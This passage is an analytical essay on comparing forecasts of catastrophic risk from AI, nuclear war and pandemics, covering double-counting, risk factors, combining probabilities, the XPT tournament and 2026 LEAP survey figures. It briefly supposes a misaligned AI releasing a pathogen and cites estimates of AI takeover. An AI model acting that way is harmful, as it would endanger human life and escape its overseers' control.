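Suppose governments regulate mostly when they have reason to worry. The chance of catastrophe could then be 18.2% with regulation and 7.6% without it, even though regulation always reduces the risk. Someone who saw only those two estimates might conclude that regulation more than doubles the danger. Estimates based on LEAP's slow- and rapid-progress scenarios need the same care, because a world in which AI progresses slowly may differ from ours in other ways too. To estimate a policy's effect, a survey has to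 ask forecasters to imagine changing only the policy and keeping everything else as they believe it to be.

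## Assigning a catastrophe to one cause and adding the causes up

A single catastrophe can belong to more than one line of a risk table. If terrorists used an AI system to design a pathogen that killed most of humanity, one forecaster might count it as a risk from AI and another as a risk from pandemics. A nuclear war could raise the same problem if it began because an AI-assisted warning system mistook a false alarm for an attack. The overlap matters because, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), almost all AI experts say they most fear a killer pathogen that someone creates with AI's help. Axios calls this scenario plausible rather than likely.

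Suppose a forecaster gives a 3% chance to a catastrophe from a pathogen designed with AI, 5% to other AI catastrophes and 2% to other pandemics. To keep things simple, assume that at most one of these happens. Her total is 10%, but her figures for AI and pandemics depend on where she puts the 3%:

| Where she counts the AI-designed pathogen | AI | Pandemics | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under AI | 8% | 2% | 10% |
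| Under pandemics | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Under both | 8% | 5% | 13% |
| Under neither | 5% | 2% | 7% |

The forecaster's risk figure for AI is four times her figure for pandemics if she counts the pathogen under AI, and the two are equal if she counts it under pandemics. Counting it under both works for someone who quotes each figure separately, but the two figures then add up to more than her total.

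Overlaps also occur within AI risk. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, the two highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for cyberattacks and weapons. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes both categories as including the use of AI to develop weapons. Someone who held both estimates could put the chance of at least one such catastrophe anywhere from 21.5% to 42.5%, depending on how much the categories overlap.

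### What counts as a risk from AI

Ord's "unaligned AI" category seems to include a pathogen that a misaligned system releases to disable humanity. But the category is ambiguous, because a pathogen that terrorists design with an obedient system could belong there or under engineered pandemics.

The XPT's organisers asked for the probability that AI "will cause" extinction, and the team summaries that Hadshar quotes suggest that participants read those words broadly. Many forecasters on one team cited a super pathogen that an AI might develop or release, by accident or on purpose. Another team thought militaries would use AI in strategic planning without understanding it well, making a nuclear war more likely. A third imagined a military computer virus that passes a simulated test and then launches a real nuclear attack. The organisers also asked about nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens,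 so participants could count the same disaster in two answers.

The XPT's narrower questions about biological risk could miss a pathogen that an AI released on purpose. Bridget Williams, who wrote up those results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that participants forecast deaths from state bioweapons, bioweapons used by non-state actors, and laboratory leaks. A release by an AI might fit none of these, because the XPT defined a non-state actor as an individual, group or organisation without official ties to a state. The experts generally gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for mass deaths from pathogens, but their estimates for the separate routes were fairly similar. Williams suggests that the experts may have been thinking of other routes, such as release by an AI. Another possibility is that one or both groups did not connect their overall estimates with their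 estimates for each route.

Other published estimates count fewer kinds of AI catastrophe. Metaculus asked about an AI "failure-mode", which probably excludes a terrorist using an AI that works as intended. James Fodor put the existential risk from unaligned AI at 0.05% over a century, but Aird notes that Fodor considered only one route and left out misuse and competition between powerful AIs. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* counts many more kinds and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe related to AGI at 11.7%. Only about half of that involves losing control of AI, so someone with the same beliefs about the future could report about 6% or about 12%, depending on which catastrophes they count. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) calls the categories in broad overviews of these risks "fairly subjective".

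Unclear cases can be divided between causes. For the XPT's question on laboratory leaks, a panel of experts would judge each outbreak, and one they gave a 30% chance of having come from a laboratory would count as 0.3 leaks. In the worked example, splitting the 3% equally would give 6.5% for AI and 3.5% for pandemics and keep the total at 10%. But the panel's 30% reflects uncertainty about what happened, whereas people would still need a rule for dividing responsibility between AI and pandemics even if they knew exactly how terrorists had used AI to make a pathogen.

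The facts may also be hard to establish. Under the rules for the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence*, the answer depends on whether reputable sources find it highly likely that bioengineering caused an outbreak. Scientists could look for signs of engineering in the pathogen's genes, but according to the rules, the findings may not be conclusive. Working out whether an AI system helped the engineers would be harder still, since people could produce the same genetic sequence with or without one.

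### Direct causes and risk factors

Some dangers do most of their damage by making other dangers worse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* uses Ord's term "existential risk factor" for a situation or event that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe, or weakens our ability to respond to one, even if it would not itself be one. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity might well survive the war, but the countries involved could use nuclear or biological weapons, or develop worse ones.

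Ord has estimated both kinds of risk for climate change. His 0.1% is for climate change as the direct cause of an existential catastrophe. In an interview that Aird quotes, Ord imagined a century in which climate change "wasn't an issue", so people who now work on it could work on other problems and international tensions would ease. He guessed very roughly that this would reduce total existential risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Aird considered whether Ord meant 0.1–1% of the total risk, which would be only 0.017–0.17 points, but decided against this reading because Ord said climate change was probably a bigger risk as a factor than as a direct cause.

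Adding that range to Ord's total would count the same risk twice. If climate change makes nuclear war more likely, his estimate for nuclear war already includes the extra risk. His total of 1 in 6, or 16.7%, is for a world with climate change, and removing climate change would lower it to between 15.7% and 16.6%.

We also can't add up the effects of several risk factors. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a catastrophe that can happen only with both a great-power war and an engineered pathogen. Preventing the war would remove the entire risk, and so would preventing anyone from engineering pathogens. Adding the two effects gives 4 percentage points, twice the actual risk.

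Even AI systems not much more capable than today's could be a risk factor. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* argues that an AI arms race could discourage safety precautions, make countries less willing to cooperate and raise the chance of a war between them. It could also divert money and attention from other dangers. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* adds that faster scientific progress could make devastating new weapons easier to create.

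AI could also reduce these risks, and the paper on near-term AI does not try to estimate the net effect. One XPT team thought AI might make nuclear first strikes either more or less feasible, and could help people develop both bioweapons and countermeasures to them.

Suppose the risk from engineered pandemics is 3%, but would be 2% without AI. A table of direct causes would put all 3% under pandemics, although AI adds one percentage point. If AI's help with vaccines outweighed its help with weapons, the risk without AI might instead be 4%. AI would then lower the risk from pandemics, even if some of the remaining 3% came from pathogens people designed with AI.

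CSER describes harm as the product of a hazard, a vulnerability to that hazard and an exposure that connects them. Most risk tables list only the hazard. An eruption that starved humanity would appear in them as a volcanic risk, even if larger food stocks would have saved most people.

### Two risks in the same century

Even if every catastrophe had a single obvious cause, the probabilities for different causes would not simply add. Suppose AI would have a 20% chance of causing human extinction this century if there were no pandemics, and pandemics would have a 10% chance if there were no AI. If the two risks are independent, the chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, so the total risk is 28%. Adding 20% and 10% gives 30%, which is too high because it double-counts the 2% chance that each would have caused extinction on its own.

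Each cause's share of the 28% depends on which is likely to strike first. If both hazard rates are constant, the chance that AI causes the extinction is

λ<sub>AI</sub> / (λ<sub>AI</sub> + λ<sub>P</sub>) × 28%

where λ<sub>AI</sub> and λ<sub>P</sub> are the hazard rates for AI and pandemics. Over the century, these come to −ln 0.8, or 0.223, for AI and −ln 0.9, or 0.105, for pandemics. AI therefore accounts for 68% of the combined hazard. That gives it about 19 of the 28 percentage points and leaves about 9 for pandemics.

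So 20% and 19% are both correct figures for AI. The 20% is the risk from AI if the other risk didn't exist, and the 19% is the chance that AI is what kills us. The difference matters when the risks are large. If AI alone posed an 80% risk and pandemics alone a 50% risk, the total would be 90%, with about 63 percentage points from AI and 27 from pandemics.

The correction is small for Ord's table. His main lines add up to 19.0%. If the risks are independent and each figure is the chance of that risk taken alone, the total falls to 17.8%, or about 1 in 5.6. Ord's published total is 1 in 6, and rounding could explain the remaining difference.

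Independence is a strong assumption. A forecaster could also reach 20% for AI and 10% for pandemics by thinking the world's institutions are equally likely to be competent or incompetent. She expects no risk from either cause if they are competent, but 40% from AI and 20% from pandemics if they are incompetent. If the two risks are independent within the incompetent scenario, the total risk there is 52%. Her overall total is then 26% rather than 28%, because both risks are concentrated in the same scenario and so overlap more.

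### What happens after the first danger

Assuming constant hazards also means assuming that both risks are spread evenly over the century. If all of the AI risk came at the start, AI would account for 20 percentage points and pandemics for 8. If all of the pandemic risk came first, AI would account for 18 and pandemics for 10. The total would be 28% in either case, provided that surviving one danger left the risk from the other unchanged.

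Advanced AI might greatly change the later risks. An aligned superintelligence might remove most other threats, as McAleese expects, partly by helping people settle in space. But an AI transition that went well at first could make biological weapons easier to build.

Let the AI transition come 20 years into the century, with a 20% chance of causing extinction at that moment. Pandemics begin with the constant yearly hazard that would give 10% over a century. The results then depend on what happens to that hazard after a safe transition:

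| Pandemic hazard after a safe transition | Extinction from AI | Extinction from pandemics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to zero | 19.6% | 2.1% | 21.7% |
| Stays the same | 19.6% | 8.4% | 28.0% |
| Doubles | 19.6% | 14.2% | 33.8% |

A forecast of pandemic risk over a century therefore depends on assumptions about AI, even if the forecaster never mentions them. Two people who give the same estimate of today's risk from pathogens could put the century's risk at 2% and 14% because they expect different things from AI.

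The date of the transition also affects the total. If a safe transition ended the risk from pandemics, having it after 80 years instead of 20 would raise the total from 21.7% to 26.5%, because people would live with that risk for another 60 years. This assumes that the delay would not make AI itself safer.

A catastrophe that humanity survives can change later risks too. A nuclear war that killed a tenth of the population might destroy chip factories and delay advanced AI beyond 2100, lowering the risk from AI this century. It might also frighten rival governments into rushing to build AI with fewer precautions.

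### Why the XPT's parts fall short of its totals

The XPT's organisers asked for the total risk in a separate question instead of calculating it from the individual causes. The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, natural pathogens and other natural causes add up to 7.98% for a 10% catastrophe by 2100, compared with the 9.05% they gave for the total. For extinction, the medians add up to 0.47%, compared with a total of 1%.

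Overlap can't explain either gap, because counting a disaster under two causes would make the parts add up to more than the total. The possibility of more than one 10% catastrophe before 2100 would also make the sum of the parts higher than the chance of at least one.

The gap between the stated total for extinction and the sum of its causes is even larger for the earlier date of 2050. Hadshar lists superforecaster medians of 0.03% for AI, 0.01% for nuclear weapons and 0.0014% for natural causes other than disease. There are no pathogen figures for 2050, but even adding the pathogen medians for the whole period to 2100 brings the sum to only 0.053%. The stated total for 2050 is 0.3%, almost six times as high.

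Part of the explanation is that the medians for individual causes need not add up to the median total. Suppose three forecasters each give 3% to the cause that worries them most and 0.1% to each of the other two, and each worries most about a different cause. Each forecaster's total is 3.2%, so the median total is also 3.2%. But the median for each cause is 0.1%, and these medians add up to only 0.3%, even though each forecaster's own figures add up and nobody has left out a cause.

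If ranking the participants by their estimates gave the same order on every question, the same person would be in the middle each time, and the medians for the separate causes would add up to the median total. According to the Forecasting Research Institute announcement, XPT participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This was only a tendency, so a participant with a typical total could still have an unusually high figure for one cause.

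Means don't have this problem, as long as the same people answer every question. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts the forecasts of all the XPT's participants, experts included, to yearly risks of extinction:

| Yearly risk of extinction | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.0129% | 0.120% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.00128% | 0.0208% |
| Natural causes other than disease | 0.00006% | 0.0084% |
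| Sum of these causes | 0.0142% | 0.149% |
| Stated total | 0.0287% | 0.165% |

The medians add up to half of the median total, but the means add up to 90% of the mean total, even without pathogens. Most of the shortfall for the group as a whole therefore seems to come from using medians. The check isn't exact, because the calculations exclude answers of zero and the number of answers varies slightly between questions. The means also depend heavily on the most worried participants (the mean for AI is nine times the median), so they are weak evidence of whether a typical participant's figures add up.

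Experts' figures are even harder to add, because they come from different people. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median biorisk expert gave 1.01% for pathogens. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement gives the median among domain experts for nuclear weapons as 0.55%. These add up to about 4.6%, while the median expert gave 6% for all causes. Only seven biorisk experts answered, and experts may worry more about their own subject than other experts do.

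### Causes without a line of their own

The rest of the gap could come from causes the XPT did not ask about separately, such as molecular nanotechnology, conventional war, climate change or a technology nobody has invented yet. We can't measure their share by subtracting the sum of the medians from the total. The organisers could subtract each participant's estimates for individual causes from that person's total and report the median remainder, though the answers on pathogens came from a separate survey that some participants skipped.

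In the 2008 Oxford survey, the medians for individual causes of extinction also add up to less than the 19% given for extinction from any cause. The eight medians total 17.6%, or 16.6% without the separate figure for nuclear wars, which "all wars" already includes. Some of the remaining categories may overlap too, since a country could use nanotech weapons in a war.

Ord's table includes one estimate for unforeseen human-caused risks and another for other human-caused risks, which include nanotechnology. Together they come to 5.3 percentage points, which is more than a quarter of the sum of his estimates for individual risks and over 50 times his estimate for nuclear war.

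Samotsvety also included a category for unexpected causes in its ten-year forecasts of events that kill more than a million people in a year. The group estimated the probability at 21%, almost as high as its figure for natural pandemics, with individual answers from 15% to 30%. One forecaster at first thought such an event extremely likely, then looked at the world's leading causes of death and found that those killing a million people a year were all diseases.

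## AI, nuclear war and pandemics on the same definitions

The XPT's superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, about 5 times the 0.074% they gave nuclear weapons. Ord gives AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within 100 years. His figure is about 135 times the superforecasters' figure for nuclear weapons, but the two come from different forecasters and cover different outcomes and periods.

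Other pairings of AI and nuclear estimates give very different ratios. The Forecasting Research Institute lists six estimates of nuclear risk over roughly the next century in its write-up of the XPT's nuclear results. The lowest is Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.005% for infinite impact, and the highest is 1.58%, a median that Aird extrapolated in 2021. Ord's 10% for AI is 2,000 times the lowest and about 6 times the highest.

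### The procedure

Harmonizing the figures for two causes takes five steps:

1. Choose the outcome, the period and the conditions before looking at the numbers.
2. Take both figures from one source, and from the same people if possible.
3. If the periods differ, convert them and say how the risk is assumed to be spread over time.
4. Convert the outcome only if the forecaster has said what share of one outcome would also count as the other. Otherwise give a range.
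5. Write each assumption next to the result that depends on it.

Choosing the outcome before comparing the figures matters because AI ranks highest on some outcomes and nuclear war on others. Anyone who chooses the outcome after seeing the figures can therefore determine which threat ranks first.

Using one source helps because a forecaster's biases affect both figures and partly cancel when we divide one by the other. Someone who is too pessimistic about everything, for example, will overestimate both risks. But a single source can still give too wide a range to be useful. Aird lists Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate for AI as 0–10%, so by their figures AI is anywhere from 0 to 2,000 times as dangerous as nuclear war.

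Conditions can distort a ratio even when both numbers come from the same tournament. The superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 was 1% if AGI arrives by 2070. Dividing that by their 0.074% for nuclear weapons gives about 14, instead of the 5 from the XPT's main questions, because only the AI figure assumes that the dangerous technology arrives. The main questions asked for estimates that took everything into account, including policies that governments might adopt, so the ratio between those estimates also depends on how well forecasters expect governments to handle each threat.

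### From 135 to 5

Working through the mixed comparison shows how much each mismatch contributes:

| Figures compared | AI | Nuclear war | AI ÷ nuclear war | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord for AI, XPT for nuclear war | 10% | 0.074% | 135 | Periods and outcomes are close enough |
| The same, both over 100 years | 10% | 0.095% | 105 | Constant hazard for nuclear war; outcomes are close enough |
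| Ord for both | 10% | 0.1% | 100 | None |
| XPT superforecasters for both | 0.38% | 0.074% | 5 | None |

The time period makes very little difference. The XPT's forecasts cover about 78 years, and extending the nuclear figure to 100 years lowers the ratio from 135 to 105. The period matters even less within a single source, because shortening it reduces two small risks with constant hazards in almost the same proportion. Ord's ratio of 100 would be 101 over 78 years, but if all of his AI risk came before 2100, the ratio would be 128.

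The mixed ratio is also close to Ord's own, but only because his 0.1% for nuclear war happens to be near the superforecasters' 0.074%, although his figure covers existential catastrophe and theirs covers extinction. Nearly all of the drop in the ratio from 100 to 5 comes from replacing his 10% for AI with their 0.38%, which is 26 times lower.

Ord hasn't said how much of his 10% is extinction, so we need an assumption to estimate how much of the factor of 26 comes from the different outcomes and how much from the different forecasters. Greenblatt thought that extinction and collapse made up about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expects from AI takeover. If a quarter of Ord's 10% were extinction, that would be 2.5%, or about 2% over 78 years at a constant hazard. The superforecasters' figure would still be about a fifth of that. The different outcomes would explain the whole gap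 only if about one in 20 of Ord's AI catastrophes killed everyone.

That calculation does not adjust Ord's nuclear figure. Some of his 0.1% presumably covers cases where survivors never rebuild, so his figure for extinction by nuclear war should be lower too, which would raise the ratio again. Most of the gap between 100 and 5 is therefore probably a real disagreement about AI.

Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between the risks, though not on their size. That is roughly true of nuclear war and natural causes, where Ord's ratio is 10 and the superforecasters' is 17. It isn't true of AI and nuclear war, where Ord's ratio is 100 and the superforecasters' is 5.

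### Ratios from one source at a time

The next table divides each source's figure for AI by the same source's figures for nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The domain experts' rows need an extra assumption, because different specialists gave the AI, nuclear and biorisk figures.

| Source and outcome | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemics | AI ÷ nuclear war | AI ÷ engineered pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
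| Ord, existential catastrophe over 100 years | 10% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 100 | 3 |
| 2008 survey, extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1% | 2% | 5 | 2.5 |
| XPT superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% | 5 | 38 |
| XPT domain experts, extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | 1% | 5.5 | 3 |
| 2008 survey, a billion deaths by 2100 | 5% | 10% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| XPT superforecasters, 10% catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.5 | 2.7 |
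| XPT domain experts, 10% catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 8% | 3% | 1.5 | 4 |

All three groups put the risk of extinction from AI at about five times the risk from nuclear war, even though their estimates for AI range from 0.38% to 5%. This agreement is weak evidence that the ratio is right, since the groups could share the same mistaken ideas about how deadly each threat is. Still, the gap of about five to one holds across sources, unlike the gap of 100 to one.

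The superforecasters thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause human extinction, but they thought nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to kill at least 10% of humanity. The 2008 respondents also thought nuclear war was twice as likely as AI to kill at least a billion people.

The reversal follows from how often forecasters expect each kind of catastrophe to finish everyone off. By the superforecasters' medians, about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about 1.9% of nuclear ones. AI is just over half as likely as nuclear war to cause a catastrophe but almost ten times as likely to turn one into extinction:

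0.53 × (17.8% ÷ 1.85%) = 5.1

In the XPT forecasts, nuclear war is more likely than AI to kill 800 million people, but AI is more likely to kill nearly 8 billion. The XPT had no question in between, so we don't know whether the order changes at half of humanity or only close to extinction. Readers could therefore draw opposite priorities from the same forecasts, depending on whether they care mostly about the number of people killed this century or about whether the species survives.

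The superforecasters' views on spending were similarly divided. Hadshar describes a survey after the tournament that asked how to spend $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything to avoid these catastrophes. The superforecasters gave the largest share to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI. When asked to allocate an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers in the actual world, they gave AI the most. Hadshar suggests they may have thought AI was underfunded, so extra money would do more good there.

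### Do the experts reverse the order too?

The domain experts' median forecasts are still higher for AI than for nuclear war on both outcomes. However, the AI forecasts come from 30 AI experts and the nuclear forecasts from 13 nuclear experts, and each group might overestimate the risk from its own subject. The ideal comparison would be between the AI experts' forecasts for AI and their own forecasts for nuclear weapons.

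Other groups' forecasts give an idea of what those might be. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for 2100:

| Group | Nuclear, 10% catastrophe | Nuclear, extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% |
| Experts in other fields | 8% | 0.19% |
| General existential risk experts | 7.24% | 0.7% |
| Public | 10% | 2% |

For the AI experts to rate a 10% catastrophe as more likely from nuclear war than from AI, their median for nuclear war would have to exceed their 12% for AI, and even the public did not go that high. AI's lead on this outcome therefore probably doesn't come from mixing two groups of specialists. The choice of group matters much more for extinction. The AI experts' 3% is 16 times the figure from experts in other fields, but 4 times the figure from general existential risk experts.

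So the reversal depends on who is forecasting AI. For a 10% catastrophe, the nuclear experts' figure for nuclear war is twice the superforecasters', while the AI experts' figure for AI is nearly six times the superforecasters'. A nuclear catastrophe is therefore more likely than an AI catastrophe by the superforecasters' figures, but less likely by the specialists' figures on their own threats.

There is some reason to be wary of the highest AI forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-run forecasts, but not short-run ones, and overestimated how much risk other people would see. The researchers suggest that people may look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. But the superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts on the questions that had answers by mid-2025,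 so this pattern isn't a good enough reason to ignore the experts.

### The ranking by 2030

Even with the same people and the same outcome, the ratio of AI to nuclear war changes with the end date:

| AI ÷ nuclear war | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 10% catastrophe, domain experts | 0.35 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.1 | 3 | 5 |
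| Extinction, domain experts | 1 | 9 | 5.5 |

In 2022, the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, and 50 times as likely to cause a 10% catastrophe. Even the specialists' figures for catastrophe by 2030 were higher for nuclear weapons than for AI. Nuclear arsenals already existed, while most of the danger from AI depended on systems that nobody had built yet.

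Anyone who used a ratio for 2100 to compare the threats over the next few years would therefore get the superforecasters' order for extinction risk wrong. The exact ratios for 2030 aren't very reliable, since some of them compare 0.0001% with 0.001%, but the change in order between 2030 and 2050 is more credible.

### How firm is the nuclear figure?

A ratio depends on both figures, and the nuclear one is uncertain despite 80 years of experience with the weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants disagreed about which events to count. Most started from a base rate of zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far fewer than 10% of humanity. Others counted any hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gives one or two events in 77 years. One team said that the choice of base rate could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

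Some participants tried counting near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis, and estimating the probability that each would have ended in war. This gives them more events to work with, but they still have to judge which incidents were near misses and how close each came to war. Some near misses may also remain secret.

The physical effects are just as uncertain. Forecasters thought killing a tenth of humanity would take either many weapons aimed at cities or a severe nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Some believed even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would. The superforecasters and nuclear experts were further apart on extinction than on catastrophe, and the institute suggests they may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war.

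The reversal depends partly on how severe nuclear winter would be. If it is much milder than the worst models predict, the superforecasters' 4% for a nuclear catastrophe may be too high. AI would rank above nuclear war if that figure fell below 2.13%, a drop of a little under half. If nuclear winter is as bad as the more worried forecasters fear, nuclear war would still rank above AI for a 10% catastrophe, and AI's lead for extinction could shrink.

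### Pandemics

AI ranks above engineered pandemics more consistently than it ranks above nuclear war. Ord, the 2008 respondents and the XPT's domain experts all rated AI about three times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause existential catastrophe or extinction. Both XPT groups also rated AI roughly three or four times as likely to cause a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity. The only exception is in the 2008 survey, where respondents rated engineered pandemics twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people.

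The superforecasters' ratio of 38 to one for extinction is the exception in size. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that participants forecast extinction from pathogens twice, before and after the tournament. The superforecasters' figure for engineered pathogens fell by a factor of about ten between the two surveys. Dividing their final figure for AI by their earlier figure for engineered pathogens would give a ratio of only about 4.

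The later answers may be just as good, because the superforecasters had by then spent months thinking about similar questions. But they had given no written reasons for their pathogen forecasts. A ratio that depends so heavily on when people answered is also a poor basis for setting priorities. The experts' figure rose slightly over the same months, though only seven biorisk experts answered the later survey, compared with 14 before the tournament.

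Natural pandemics also belong in a comparison with "pandemics" as a whole. Adding the superforecasters' 1% for natural pathogens to their 0.8% for engineered ones gives 1.8% for a 10% catastrophe. AI's lead then shrinks from 2.7 to one to 1.2 to one. It hardly changes for extinction, where they thought natural pathogens posed very little risk. (Medians for separate causes add up only roughly.)

At a lower death toll, pandemics could easily be the most likely cause. The superforecasters gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years at some point before 2100, and a 3.63% chance for a natural one. The XPT had no matching question about AI. Any AI disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would also kill more than 1%, so a superforecaster with the median views should give at least a 2.13% chance of an AI disaster above the 1% threshold, but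 we can't say how much more.

Forecasters have some history to start from when estimating the risk of natural pandemics. Williams reports that teams usually put the historical rate of a pathogen killing over 1% of the population at 0.1–0.5% a year. The most common figures, 0.3–0.35%, imply a 20–24% chance by 2100. The superforecasters' 3.63% is around six times lower, mostly because they expected vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance to help. Even with this record, the comparison with AI can change sixfold depending on how much protection people expect from modern medicine.

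Ord and the superforecasters also rank nuclear war and engineered pandemics in opposite orders. Ord thinks an engineered pandemic is about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were 7.4 times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement was surprised by the superforecasters' ranking, since people in the effective altruism movement usually rank engineered pandemics higher. The XPT's domain experts fell between Ord and the superforecasters, judging engineered pandemics about twice as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

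### What LEAP found in 2026

The XPT's forecasts date from 2022, before ChatGPT came out. In the ninth wave of LEAP, in May and June 2026, the median expert gave AI a 2% chance of directly causing a 10% catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave 15%. The institute then divided each person's AI figure by their total. AI's median share of the risk was 67% in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

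Calculating each person's share first avoids dividing one group's median by another's. A share also works better than a ratio of AI to nuclear war when some forecasters answer zero. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, 10 of 161 XPT participants put the chance of nuclear extinction at exactly zero, so their ratios would require dividing by zero. Only 5 of 157 gave zero for extinction from all causes, which is the denominator of the share.

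The experts disagreed about whether the other causes are separate from AI. In their written reasons, those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without AI. Those who gave it a smaller share thought the other main threats were substantial on their own.

The experts seem to expect rapid AI progress to increase the total risk, not just to move nuclear wars and pandemics into the AI category. If they were only reclassifying these events, the total would be the same in both scenarios. In the slow scenario, a 2% risk from AI that makes up 30% of the total implies a total of about 6.7%, less than half the 15% in the rapid scenario. The risk from other causes hardly changes, at about 4.7 percentage points in the slow scenario and 5 in the rapid one. This comparison assumes that the median share can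 be applied to the median risk.

### A range without a middle

The 2% and 10% estimates, for slow and rapid progress, set limits on the experts' median overall estimate but don't give it directly. Each expert's overall estimate is an average of her estimates for different speeds of progress, weighted by how likely she thinks each speed is. If her estimate is lowest for slow progress and highest for rapid progress, her overall estimate must lie between the two. If this is true of every expert, the median overall estimate must lie between 2% and 10%. It would then be lower than the 12% from the XPT's AI experts in 2022, though LEAP's panel is broader and includes economists and policy specialists.

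The limits would fail if many experts thought that progress even slower than the slow scenario would be much safer, or that progress faster than the rapid scenario would be much more dangerous. LEAP's slow scenario still includes substantial progress. In the version from the first wave, in 2025, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours.

Narrowing the range requires a weight for each scenario. LEAP's first wave asked experts what percentage of the LEAP panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best description of events. The average expert's answers were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, which leaves 49% for the moderate scenario. The institute originally reported these forecasts of the panel's choices as probabilities of the scenarios themselves, which would have supplied the weights.

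The share of votes an expert expects a scenario to get can differ from the probability she gives it. For example, she might think there is a 10% chance of rapid progress, in which case 90% of the panel will choose "rapid", and a 90% chance of moderate progress, in which case 15% will still choose "rapid". She should then expect "rapid" to get about 23% of the votes. But for an expert who thinks the panel will always agree on what happened, an answer of 23% would mean a 23% probability.

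In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the Effective Altruism Forum writer titotal argued that many respondents had probably misunderstood the question, which was long and complex and did not remind them that it was about votes. If so, some of the answers may be probabilities after all, but nobody can tell which. The LEAP team corrected its wording, explained that it wanted a question it could later score, and maintained that the problem did not affect its main findings. titotal recommended asking directly for the probability of each kind of progress and adding other questions that the team could score.

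Taking the disputed weights at face value shows how much they matter. If the moderate scenario carried a 5% risk, the overall risk would be

0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 5% + 0.23 × 10% = 5.3%

Reducing the weight on rapid progress to 10% and adding the difference to the moderate scenario lowers this only to 4.7%. The 5% risk for the moderate scenario is a bigger problem because it is invented. That risk could be anywhere from 2% to 10%, which would put the overall figure between 3.8% and 7.8% with the original weights. This range also combines average weights from 2025 with median risks from 2026, so it may not match any panelist's forecast.

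### Harm far below a 10% catastrophe

The highest probability in the same wave is for a much smaller event. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. A catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would involve about 16 million times as many deaths as the 50-death threshold.

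If such an event occurs, both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives overall chances of about 31% and 16%, assuming that the condition refers to an event by 2050. The forecasters most often expected AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They mentioned transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often.

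A similar threshold for pandemics would be almost useless, because ordinary outbreaks kill more than 50 people. The 62% figure is consistent with the much lower figures for a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, because some forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before anything that deadly happened.

The panel's median expert and median superforecaster also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count as such a restriction because the company had already released both systems.

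Other answers concerned political and financial harms. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies now among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. The median expert also expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 with rapid progress and $46 billion with slow progress, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. Neither outcome would count towards the 2% or the 10% unless it also led to mass death.

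### AI against nuclear war in the two scenarios

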